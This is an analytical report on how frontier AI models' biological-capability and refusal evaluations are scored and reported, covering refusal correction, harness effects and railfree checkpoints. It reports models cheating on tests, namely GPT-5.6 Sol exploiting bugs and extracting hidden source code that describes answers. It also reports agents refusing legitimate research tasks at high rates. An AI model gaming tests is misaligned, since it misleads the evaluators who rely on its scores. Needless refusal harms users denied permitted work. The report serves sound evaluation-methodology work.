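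OpenAI's treatment of refusals on the tacit-knowledge test is a good example of useful disclosure. OpenAI charts a low score for GPT-5.4 but explains in the text that this score, unlike the others, is not adjusted for refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 65% without the adjustment and 83.8% with every refusal or partial "safe completion" counted as a success. Those answers made up about 19% of the total, and excluding them gives a refusal-corrected score of 65 / 81.2, or about 80%. GPT-5.4 can therefore score far below the threshold, level with it or above it, depending on how refusals and safe completions are counted.

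Other parts are harder to check. On TroubleshootingBench, Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggests that the test may be saturated and the difference may be noise. Noise is plausible, since a 48% score on 156 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. Saturation at 48% is as doubtful as Anthropic's similar claim about VCT. OpenAI also says that it tried various elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", but it doesn't list which ones it used on each biological test.

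Reasoning effort is better documented. The July card shows performance curves across effort levels instead of a single score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) states that the company runs capability tests at maximum effort and safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting available to users. Both choices make sense, since maximum effort shows more of what the model can do and OpenAI says the lowest setting reflects the vast majority of use. But the two sets of results describe different configurations, so a reader who combines them assumes that the model is as safe at maximum effort as at the lowest setting, which these tests don't establish.

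OpenAI calls the maximum-effort result an "upper bound" on capabilities, and later in the same document calls its evaluations a "lower bound". Both can be right in a limited sense, because the result is the highest among the available effort settings, but better prompts, tools or fine-tuning could still raise it.

In the August document, OpenAI also explains why it skipped one of its three biological design tests on the updated model. It uses a majority rule, and the other two results were already below their thresholds for "Critical", the next level up, so the third couldn't have changed the classification. For the skipped test, OpenAI cites the July model's score of 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. Both models are called GPT-5.6 Sol and both remained in use, so a Sol score is ambiguous without the month.

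Changes to a report after publication can matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. Nineteen days after releasing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days. It credited the Center for AI Safety's contribution to VCT and changed the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on a non-biological benchmark from "max" to "high". Both developers published a change log, without which readers could quote different figures from what looks like the same document.

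Model names are also becoming less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing some biology and cybersecurity tasks. If Fable scored lower than Mythos on a biological test, the safeguards would be the obvious explanation.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

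Some test details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold these details without losing marks, provided the developers share them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Developers can also redact part of a sample question. One invented example hides the pathogen and the method but still shows the length of the answer and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. Publishing a single question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

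The same arrangement covers commercial secrets, including elicitation methods that a developer doesn't want rivals to copy. It is less useful for comparing scores. An outside reviewer can confirm that a developer elicited its model well, but readers still won't know whether another developer used the same tools or number of attempts. Developers have little excuse for omitting the answer format, effort setting, use of tools and number of runs, which are rarely hazardous or valuable enough to hide. The reviewer also needs enough access and independence for the statement to be credible. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, addresses this problem.

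Developers might also object that they have no time, since they often test models under intense commercial pressure. Some safety teams have had only days or even hours to consider results before a release. STREAM argues that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet, that a checklist could save time, and that outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best. This is convincing for facts that a developer already has. Producing a new expert baseline or checking an automated grader takes more work, although the developer can do much of it before the model is ready. To meet one of STREAM's criteria, developers must also state how much time their staff had.

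The most serious objection to STREAM is that a poor test can get a perfect score. A developer can even earn full marks on the criterion for checking an automated grader by briefly explaining why it didn't check. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because they want outsiders to be able to find the weaknesses. That works only if outsiders have the expertise and time to look, and if nobody treats a high score as proof that a test is good. Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI, a research group, examines the separate question of whether the tests measure the risk at all.

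## Two assessments of OpenAI models: refusals, checkpoints and settings

In 2026 SecureBio tested two OpenAI models before their release: GPT-5.5 in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of its limited release on 26 June. It used the same four knowledge benchmarks both times, but the scores are not easy to compare. One of GPT-5.5's scores rose by more than six points after SecureBio first published it, and some of the older models in the comparison had refused large parts of the tests.

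### Access and scores

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally screen biological requests to its API (the interface through which other software uses a model), but the checkpoints themselves could still refuse requests. SecureBio ran the knowledge tests only on the later checkpoint, at "xhigh" reasoning effort and for at least ten epochs.

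For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again turned off the filters and provided several checkpoints. SecureBio reports results for the representative launch candidate and for a railfree version of the same checkpoint. Its summary post leaves the access dates and effort setting to a longer technical report.

Besides the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio used two text-only tests modelled on it. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. World-Class Bio, by contrast, has 96 open-answer questions about things that only a handful of specialists know, graded with a rubric.

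| Test | GPT-5.5 | Refused by GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None | 53.5% |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None | 60.0% |
| Human pathogens | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% | 68.3% |

The last column comes from OpenAI's system card, which gives the score of the strongest configuration SecureBio reported for each test. That configuration could be a normal checkpoint or the railfree version. SecureBio's rounded scores for GPT-5.6 Sol match three of the four figures, so only the configuration behind the human pathogen score is in doubt.

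The margins of error cover only the variation between runs. On World-Class Bio, the choice of questions would add a standard error of about 5 points, though this matters less when comparing two models on the same questions.

Both models beat every human specialist on all four tests, except that one specialist, who answered only two World-Class Bio questions, did better than GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model SecureBio had previously seen beat every specialist on the virology test.

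SecureBio also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent harness. It reports that without Codex the model scored about 54% on virology, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Bio. These match the highest scores in OpenAI's card. If OpenAI chose those scores from all the runs, including those in Codex, the harness added at most a fraction of a percentage point and may have lowered some scores. That is plausible for a knowledge test, where the model mostly reads a question and answers it.

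The choice of question set may have mattered more. In OpenAI's own run of the virology test, on its 350-question set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, two points away from the model's other virology score in the same system card.

### Scoring a model that refuses

On the molecular biology test, only Claude Opus 4 ranked above GPT-5.5, and it had refused over half of the questions. SecureBio ranked Claude Opus 4 by its refusal-corrected score, and the model did better on the questions it answered than GPT-5.5 did on the whole test.

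Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 32 of the rest correctly. Its raw score is 32% and its refusal-corrected score is 64%. If it had answered every question, its score could have been anywhere from 32%, with none of the refused questions right, to 82%, with all of them right. In general, if a model refuses r of N questions and answers c correctly, the range runs from c/N to (c + r)/N, so its width equals the refusal rate.

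The 64% is a good estimate of the full score only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. There is no strong reason to expect this, because models refuse questions that look hazardous, and those may be more specialised or about a different subject. The problem is worst on the human pathogen test, where Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions. Its refusal-corrected score there was higher than GPT-5.5's, but its score on the full test could fall anywhere in a range more than 90 points wide. On its charts, SecureBio fades the points for models that refused more than 25% of a test and adds a warning sign above 90%.

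Even moderate refusal rates can change how models rank. SecureBio calls GPT-5.5's 53.2% on World-Class Bio the second-highest score of any frontier model it had tested, but names three OpenAI models with higher refusal-corrected scores. Each of the three refused about 16% of the questions, which is enough to estimate the other figures. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that 53.2% is a raw score, since that fits the description "second highest".

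| Model | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals excluded | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 53.1% | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.0% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2% | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.2% | 55.9% | 58.1% |

GPT-5.5 ties with GPT-5.2 Pro for first among the four models if refusals count as wrong, and comes last if they don't. The first column of scores indicates what an ordinary user could get out of these models. The other two are more relevant to the models' knowledge, but the ranges overlap too much to establish an order.

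Some refusals earn marks, although the discussion so far assumes that they don't. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5's answers sometimes contained a refusal statement followed by a partial or complete solution, mostly on agent tasks. When SecureBio corrected the scores on its protein-design test, it dropped every run that contained a refusal statement, regardless of the quality of the rest of the answer. Every run of one task contained such a statement, so that task had no corrected score, even though the model had earned marks on it. Evaluators therefore have to define a refusal before they count refusals. A high refusal rate may also make a model look safer than it is.

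### Ways to deal with the missing answers

One remedy is to compare models only on questions that all of them answered. Suppose a second model answers all 100 questions in the earlier example. It is correct on 36 of the 50 that the first model answered and 24 of the 50 that the first model refused. Its overall score is 60%, below the first model's refusal-corrected 64%. But on the 50 questions both answered, the second model scores 72% and the first scores 64%. Refusal correction wrongly ranked the first model higher because that model had refused the harder half of the test.

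A common subset works well for two models with few refusals, but it shrinks as more models are added. If two models each refuse 35% of questions independently, about 42% of the test remains (0.65²), and a third such model reduces this to 27%. The overlap should be larger in practice, because models tend to refuse similar questions. Even so, adding Opus 4 to a ranking on the human pathogen test would leave less than a tenth of the questions. The subset also excludes the most sensitive questions, which are probably the most important for judging misuse, and every model's score may change when a new model is added.

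Testing a railfree model, which has no filters or safety fine-tuning, provides the missing answers, so evaluators don't have to correct for refusals. SecureBio asks developers for these versions so that it can assess what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. In one of SecureBio's agent tests, on DNA order screening, GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version set a record. Refusal correction would have been useless here because, with no answered runs, the corrected score is zero divided by zero and the possible range is 0 to 100%.

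The GPT-5.5 checkpoints SecureBio tested had no filters but kept their learned refusals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had better access for its own biological tests. According to OpenAI, CAISI received a representative launch checkpoint and another with reduced refusals. It found no broad increase in security-relevant biological capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. The helpful-only model was a sensible reference because an ordinary GPT-5 might have looked weaker just by refusing more.

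Railfree models also have drawbacks. The training that removes refusals can change a model's accuracy, as it may have done with GPT-5 Thinking. Also, only the developer can supply a railfree model. SecureBio could compare a railfree GPT-5.6 Sol with the public version of another developer's model, but that model's refusals would still affect the comparison.

The easiest remedy is to publish the raw score and the refusal rate. Readers can then calculate the corrected score and the full range. This shows whether the missing answers matter, although it doesn't recover them. GPT-5.5's refusals on the human pathogen test could shift its score by only 0.1 points, so interpreting that result doesn't require a railfree model. Evaluators should probably always publish these two numbers, use a common subset to rank models with modest refusal rates, and insist on a railfree model when the result will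 determine which safeguards a developer needs.

### An unexplained change in GPT-5.5's score

SecureBio's post on GPT-5.6 Sol says the new model scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a GPT-5.5 score of about 59%, but the earlier report gave 53.2%. OpenAI's July system card gives 59.7%. The newer model's improvement is therefore about nine points or about fifteen, depending on the GPT-5.5 score used for comparison.

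Refusals alone can't explain the change. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions in April, and answering all of those correctly would have raised its score only to 58.1%. The 6.5-point difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the ±0.6 is a standard error and the later score is about as precise, the standard error of the difference is about 0.85 points.

A difference between checkpoints is a more plausible explanation for the gap. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.5 card that the versions SecureBio tested "differ slightly from the deployed model", and that SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the deployed one. The 59.7% could well come from that rerun, although no published statement confirms it and 6.5 points would be a large gain from a slight difference.

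SecureBio might also have rerun GPT-5.5 in a different harness. Using Codex made little or no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on this test, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because harnesses affect models differently. The reasoning effort might also have changed.

Another possibility is that the model's answers stayed much the same and the grading changed. In June SecureBio launched its public dashboard, with all scores computed in one standardised pipeline. If the pipeline uses a different grader or a revised rubric, scores would change on World-Class Bio, where a grader judges open answers, but not on the virology test, which has a fixed answer key. If GPT-5.5's later scores on the other tests also rose, the checkpoint or its settings probably changed, whereas a rise on World-Class Bio alone would make a grading change more likely. Regrading the saved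 answers from April would test the grading explanation directly.

The change is unexplained for now. The nine-point gain is probably the better estimate, because SecureBio chose that comparison and had access to the conditions behind both scores. Subtracting 53.2 from 68.3 compares results that may have come from different models, settings or graders. SecureBio's policy is to publish errata when it finds errors or changes its mind, and a sentence explaining where the new figure came from would be enough here.

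The gain over the previous record is smaller than either figure. GPT-5.2 Pro held that record on World-Class Bio with a refusal-corrected score of 63.2% (±3.8 points), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about five points higher. If the ±3.8 is a standard error, the lead is only about 1.3 standard errors.

Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by testing the version the developer will release. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a railfree version and a guide to setting up Codex.

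### Comparing refusal rates

Evaluators sometimes want to measure the refusals themselves. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark of 542 prompts to do this. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand and agreed on them over three rounds of review. Of the prompts, 249 ask for the most hazardous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should refuse to discuss with the general public but could discuss with verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary, and a model should answer them all. A model gets one score for the share of the 398 prompts in the first two groups that it refuses and another for the share of the harmless prompts that it answers.

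In the April assessment, GPT-5.5 answered harmless prompts about as often as GPT-5.4 but refused fewer dangerous prompts. SecureBio drew no conclusion about whether GPT-5.5 would refuse less once released, because GPT-5.4's figure included refusals by OpenAI's filters, which OpenAI had turned off for GPT-5.5.

The comparison could be misleading. Suppose two models each refuse 60% of dangerous prompts by themselves, and filters would block half of the rest, raising the refusal rate to 80%. An evaluator who tests one model with filters and the other without will find a 20-point difference between two equally cautious models. SecureBio would have to test GPT-5.4 without filters as well to compare the models themselves, or test both with filters to compare what users encounter.

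Over three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rise by almost 30% after Google added refusals at the API level, with no loss on the harmless prompts. In the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse fewer dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A refusal rate therefore needs a date as well as a model name, because a developer can change its filters without announcing a new model.

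Wintermute et al. (2026) also found that filters caused most refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark for AI agents with 61 legitimate biological research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. On BioTIER, by contrast, every model that SecureBio tested answered at least 75% of the harmless prompts, and most answered nearly all of them. So a model that rarely refuses harmless questions on one benchmark might still refuse many legitimate research tasks on another.

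OpenAI's account of the April results is more favourable than SecureBio's. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that the tested checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" against giving actionable and dual-use knowledge than its previous leading model. SecureBio's own report describes their behaviour as consistent with that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have been summarising an earlier draft, or the impressions of the biologists who questioned the model by hand. The published BioTIER results don't support a claim that the guardrails improved.

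SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release, presumably with the filters on. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of safe ones. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-5.5's April results, which were obtained without filters.

The 66% refusal rate could also result from quite different behaviours. If it covers both groups of prompts that the public shouldn't get answers to, a model could reach 63% by refusing all 249 of the most hazardous prompts and answering all 149 about dual-use research. That would be reasonable for a model available only to trusted organisations, provided they included verified researchers. A model that refused two thirds of each group would score almost the same but answer more than 80 of the most hazardous prompts. Separate refusal rates for the two groups would show which of these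 models GPT-5.6 Sol more closely resembles.

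## Agent benchmarks: scores that belong to a model and its harness

An agent benchmark gives a model a task to carry out over many steps, usually on a computer. The harness runs each command the model issues and returns the result, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Because the harness takes part in every step, small differences in its design add up. Suppose a task takes 20 commands, each with a 3% chance of failing for some trivial reason. If the harness ends the run at the first failure, the model finishes 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). If it allows one retry per command, the same model finishes 98% of the time.

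The token budget can matter just as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Evaluators also have to decide which software to install beforehand, whether the agent can use the internet, and which shortcuts count as cheating.

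### ABC-Bench and ABLE

SecureBio has two main agent benchmarks in biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, testing the screening of DNA orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. ABLE follows a protein-design project through one planning task and eight practical steps. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on it in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, and seven of the models refused everything.

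ABC-Bench and ABLE both run in Inspect, with ten runs per task and partial credit for incomplete answers. However, ABC-Bench uses the maximum reasoning effort each model supports, while ABLE uses high effort or 16,000 reasoning tokens.

Each ABLE prompt includes the correct results of any earlier steps it depends on, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. This makes it easier to see where a model fails, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent could complete the project alone. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight practical steps. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole workflow by multiplying the success rates for the steps. For Gemini 3 Pro, that gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 (the other four rates were 1), or 2.7%.

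The choice of summary score can reverse a ranking. On the step where agents operate the design software, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.86 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.76, but Gemini had five perfect runs out of ten and Claude had four. With so few runs, neither difference is strong evidence that one model is better.

How early stops are scored matters more. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 on the same step because it often stopped without using any tools. Excluding those runs raises its average to 0.97, although the two figures imply that only three runs remained. Human experts averaged 0.86, so DeepSeek is either far below expert level or above it, depending on whether early stops count. Stopping early is a weakness in an agent that has to work alone, but a harness that told the model to continue might have fixed it.

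The expert baselines also have problems. Eleven specialists took three of the nine ABLE tasks, with one to four hours for each. On the software step, specialists with the preferred experience of such tools averaged 0.94, and the others averaged 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86, which is between the two averages.

Experts spent a total of 175 hours on ABC-Bench and averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on its three tasks. Every model beat the median expert on each task for which it had a score. But Liu and colleagues think the format put the experts at a disadvantage, because they had to write code where a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* also names coding as the area where models most consistently outpaced experts. Liu and colleagues did give the experts one advantage in scoring by correcting simple syntax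 errors in their code, such as bad indentation. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the same kind of error, which SecureBio counts among the model's weaknesses.

In SecureBio's April tests, GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three ABC-Bench tasks without setting a record. GPT-5.4 was easy to match on the screening task because it had refused every attempt at it in Liu and colleagues' tests. On ABLE, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the leading models in the runs it didn't refuse, but there were too few of these for a firm conclusion.

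GPT-5.6 Sol later achieved the best results on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the high-level planning. SecureBio also tested it on the newer ReproBAIT, in which an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the paper about it. Sol's versions recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, equal to or slightly better than any other model's.

SecureBio doesn't name the harness in its summary of these results. It ran Sol's knowledge tests both with and without Codex. If it also used Codex for the agent tests, and compared the results with older ones from Inspect, some of Sol's lead could be due to the harness.

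### Partial answers after a refusal

A model usually either answers a knowledge question or refuses it, but an agent can refuse at the start of a run and still do much of the work. In one ABLE task, GPT-5.5 declined to recommend a design tool for the stated purpose, then named several suitable tools as general information.

On several tasks, GPT-5.5's average score was higher than the share of runs in which it didn't refuse, so some runs with refusals must have earned marks. For example, if 30% of runs contain no refusal, those runs can add at most 0.30 to the average. An average of 0.45 would then mean that runs with refusals contributed at least 0.15.

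In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at a task. Four contain no refusal and have an average score of 0.9. Three contain a refusal but still end with an answer that scores 0.6. The other three end with no answer.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Any run with a refusal statement scores zero | 0.36 |
| Every run is scored on what the agent submitted | 0.54 |
| Runs with no answer are excluded | 0.77 |
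| All runs with a refusal statement are excluded | 0.90 |

Evaluators already use different rules for refusals. The ABC-Bench paper counts a run as refused if the API blocks it, or if the agent cites safety concerns and submits nothing or only a partial answer. A complete answer that follows a warning is therefore still scored. SecureBio left such runs out of GPT-5.5's corrected ABLE scores.

The score of 0.54 best describes the help a user would get. The 0.90 score is corrected for refusals and has the same weakness as refusal-corrected scores on knowledge tests.

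### The same model in different harnesses

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, publishes a separate result for each pairing of model and harness. *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tested agents on 111 tasks that required interpreting published experimental data, and a program checked the answers. Every model ran at maximum effort, three times per task. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the original papers.

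The 22 configurations combined 11 models with five harnesses. All the models ran in a shared harness called PI, and most also ran in their developer's own harness (Claude Code, Codex or Grok Build). The table gives the pass rate, excluding refusals, for every model that ran in more than one harness.

| Model | PI | Developer's own harness | Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 43% | 50% | 45% |
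| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 37% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 37% | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 42% | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40% | – | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38% | 32% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 29% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 27% | – |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by between zero and about eight points. Scores also vary randomly between runs, and with 333 runs per configuration, the standard error of the difference between two scores could be up to about four points. Chance could easily explain a gap of two or three points, but it is less likely to explain one of seven or eight.

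Five models scored higher in their developer's own harness than in PI, and three scored lower, so evaluators can't assume that a developer's harness gets the best performance from its model. Even when two models run in the same harness, their ranking can depend on which harness it is. GPT-5.6 Sol scores nine points higher than GPT-5.5 when both run in PI, but five points lower when both run in Codex.

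Refusals account for part of the harness effect. Claude Opus 5 refused 9% of its runs in Mini-SWE-Agent and 17% in the other two harnesses. All the Claude refusals came from filters at the API, so the harness may affect refusals by changing the text the filters receive. Reports of refusal rates should therefore name both the model and the harness, as LatchBio does in BioSecBench-Refusal.

A harness that triggers more refusals can make a model look more capable if refused runs are excluded from the score. On one group of 13 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 100% of the runs it didn't refuse in PI and 58% in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues explain that in PI the model refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code. When refusals count as failures, the two scores are 38% and 36%. Counting them this way also changes the overall winner from Opus 5 in Claude Code to Grok 4.6 in Grok Build,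 which leads by 44.1% to 42.3%.

### Failures that a person could fix

An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with biology. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents, first asking them to choose suitable software for various biological jobs. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario.

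The agents then had to operate two specialised tools, working in a ReAct harness (a simple loop of reasoning and action) and in Cursor's commercial command-line agent. Most could do this at least some of the time, but few did so consistently. Lee and colleagues attribute many of the failures to difficulty working autonomously and handling data. They also found that adding biological detail to the prompt didn't reliably help. That makes sense if the agents were mostly failing at the computing, since biological detail wouldn't help them correct errors such as a badly formatted file.

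The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that Grok did worst in the study mainly because it didn't realise it could run the software on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. A human user could have solved this with one sentence. The result is fair if the test measures what an agent can do alone, but it understates how much the model could help someone who is there to answer its questions.

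An experiment in the ABC-Bench paper suggests how much such help can improve results. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write code for a laboratory robot, and a human assistant passed any error messages back to it. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model had been less successful in the simulated version of the task, even though it had a simulator for checking its work. Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check thoroughly, whereas in the laboratory it kept revising until the code ran. It might have done as well in the simulated version if the harness had returned errors automatically.

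### One common harness or the best one for each model

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI argues that the right harness depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. To find out whether a system can do something, the evaluator should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have, because a weaker one can miss the capability. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on long cybersecurity exercises in a harness that used compaction, a way of preserving important information as a run gets longer. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, since many users will work with them there.

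A common harness makes score differences easier to attribute to the models. If each developer supplies its own, one model may score higher only because its developer spent more time on the software. Keeping the harness fixed also makes it easier to compare models over time. METR reran earlier models when it moved its tests to Inspect, so that the change of software wouldn't look like progress in AI.

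OpenAI accepts this argument for comparisons, and recommends either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand. It suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents because the code is open. Competitors might reasonably object to being tested in OpenAI's software, though LatchBio's results don't suggest that Codex always favours OpenAI's models, since two of the four did worse in it than in PI.

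Suppose a model scores 60% in an evaluator's standard harness and 95% in a harness its developer designed for it. The 95% is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable support, but the 60% is the figure to compare with other models' scores in the standard harness, because the extra 35 points came with the change of harness.

Publishing both kinds of score is probably best for biological tests. Developers can base decisions about safeguards on the higher score, whichever harness it came from. However, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three harnesses are equally good for a model and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest will exceed the true value by about 2.5 points on average. A model tested in three harnesses therefore has an advantage over one tested only once. Evaluators can remove this advantage by rerunning the model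 in its highest-scoring harness and reporting only the new result.

### Three results from one set of runs

An agent can also pass a test without doing the intended work. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any public model it had previously tested in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

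METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol has three possible values for this measure.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

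All three values come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's usual rule gives 11.3 hours, but METR doesn't regard any of the values as a robust measurement. Excluding the suspect runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it isn't a neutral compromise. Excluding refusals causes the same problem when a model refuses the hardest questions.

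This was an unusually severe case. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same rule could still get different rates.

Whether searching the literature counts as a shortcut or as good research depends on the task. Finding the original paper would defeat the purpose of BioSecBench-Function, whereas ABLE gives agents web search because reading the literature is part of the work. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored highest on an ABLE task that required literature research, yet it made little or no use of its tools. Cai and colleagues think it may have been reciting from its training data, which wouldn't break any rule but would mean that the score reflects memory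 more than research skill.

### What to state before a biological test

If evaluators choose these rules after seeing the results, they can pick the ones that give the answer they prefer, perhaps without meaning to. The table gives examples of rules that an evaluator could publish in advance, or file with an outside body if the details are sensitive.

| Choice | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare five models; make no claim about the most each can do |
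| Harness | One named version for all models, with results in each developer's own harness reported separately |
| Budget | Ten runs per task, each with up to 5 million tokens and four hours |
| Computer | Specialised software already installed; no graphics processor, and the prompt tells the agent so |
| Internet | Web search on, with the papers that contain the answers blocked |
| Main score | Average with partial credit; share of perfect runs also reported |
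| Early stops | One automatic reminder to continue, after which the run is scored as it stands |
| Technical faults | Rerun if the evaluator's server fails, but not if the agent's own code does |
| Refusals | Score whatever the agent submits, and report how many runs contain a refusal |
| Shortcuts | Reading hidden files or altering the grader counts as failure; a reviewer checks every perfect run |
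| Human baseline | Same task and time limit, but experts may use their normal software |

An evaluator who wants to find the limit of a model's abilities needs to choose the budget carefully. Testing at two or three budgets shows whether the score has levelled off. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may not stop someone who can afford to keep trying. In LatchBio's tests, Opus 5 in Claude Code cost $1.34 per run and passed about half the runs it didn't refuse, or roughly $2.70 per correct answer. Grok 4.6 in Grok Build cost $0.57 per run and passed 44%, or about $1.30 per correct answer. These figures matter most for tasks where the user can recognise a correct answer, because otherwise the user has no way to choose between the answers that repeated attempts produce.

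Evaluators can't foresee every way an agent might refuse, stall or cheat. When the rules don't cover a case, they can save the full record of each run and publish the score under each reasonable interpretation, as METR did. If all the scores fall on the same side of a safety threshold, the choice of interpretation doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the developer should treat the result as unresolved and not use the lowest score to justify weaker safeguards.

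## SecureBio's dashboard: one index across changing tests

In June 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard called "Trends in Biology". SecureBio says it covers more than three years of models from nine companies on over a dozen measures, from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to agent tests such as ABC-Bench. The dashboard also shows BioTIER results, and SecureBio updates it as new models and tests come out. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $18,550 for the project in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025).

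SecureBio highlights that leading models have passed the human expert baselines and that capabilities are still rising. Neither result was new, as Cai had shown an early version of the dashboard in December 2025 that plotted each test separately, with scores rising on all of them. The dashboard's more useful feature is that all its scores come from one standardised pipeline with identical configurations, whereas sites such as TakeOverBench combine scores from several sources.

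A chart that covers several years has two problems that a one-off comparison doesn't. The evaluator will probably change the pipeline at some point, and tests that distinguished 2023 models from one another may be too easy for 2026 models. The dashboard's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, can help with the second problem.

### Rerunning old models

Reasoning effort is hard to keep the same across models because their settings don't match exactly and many older models have none. SecureBio has used different effort rules for ABC-Bench and ABLE, and it didn't say in its launch announcement which rule it uses for the dashboard.

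Changes to an evaluation pipeline can look like progress in AI. Suppose model A scored 40% in 2024, and model B scores 52% in 2026 after the evaluator has replaced the grader. If A scores 46% when the evaluator reruns it with the new grader, only half of the 12-point gain came from the change of model.

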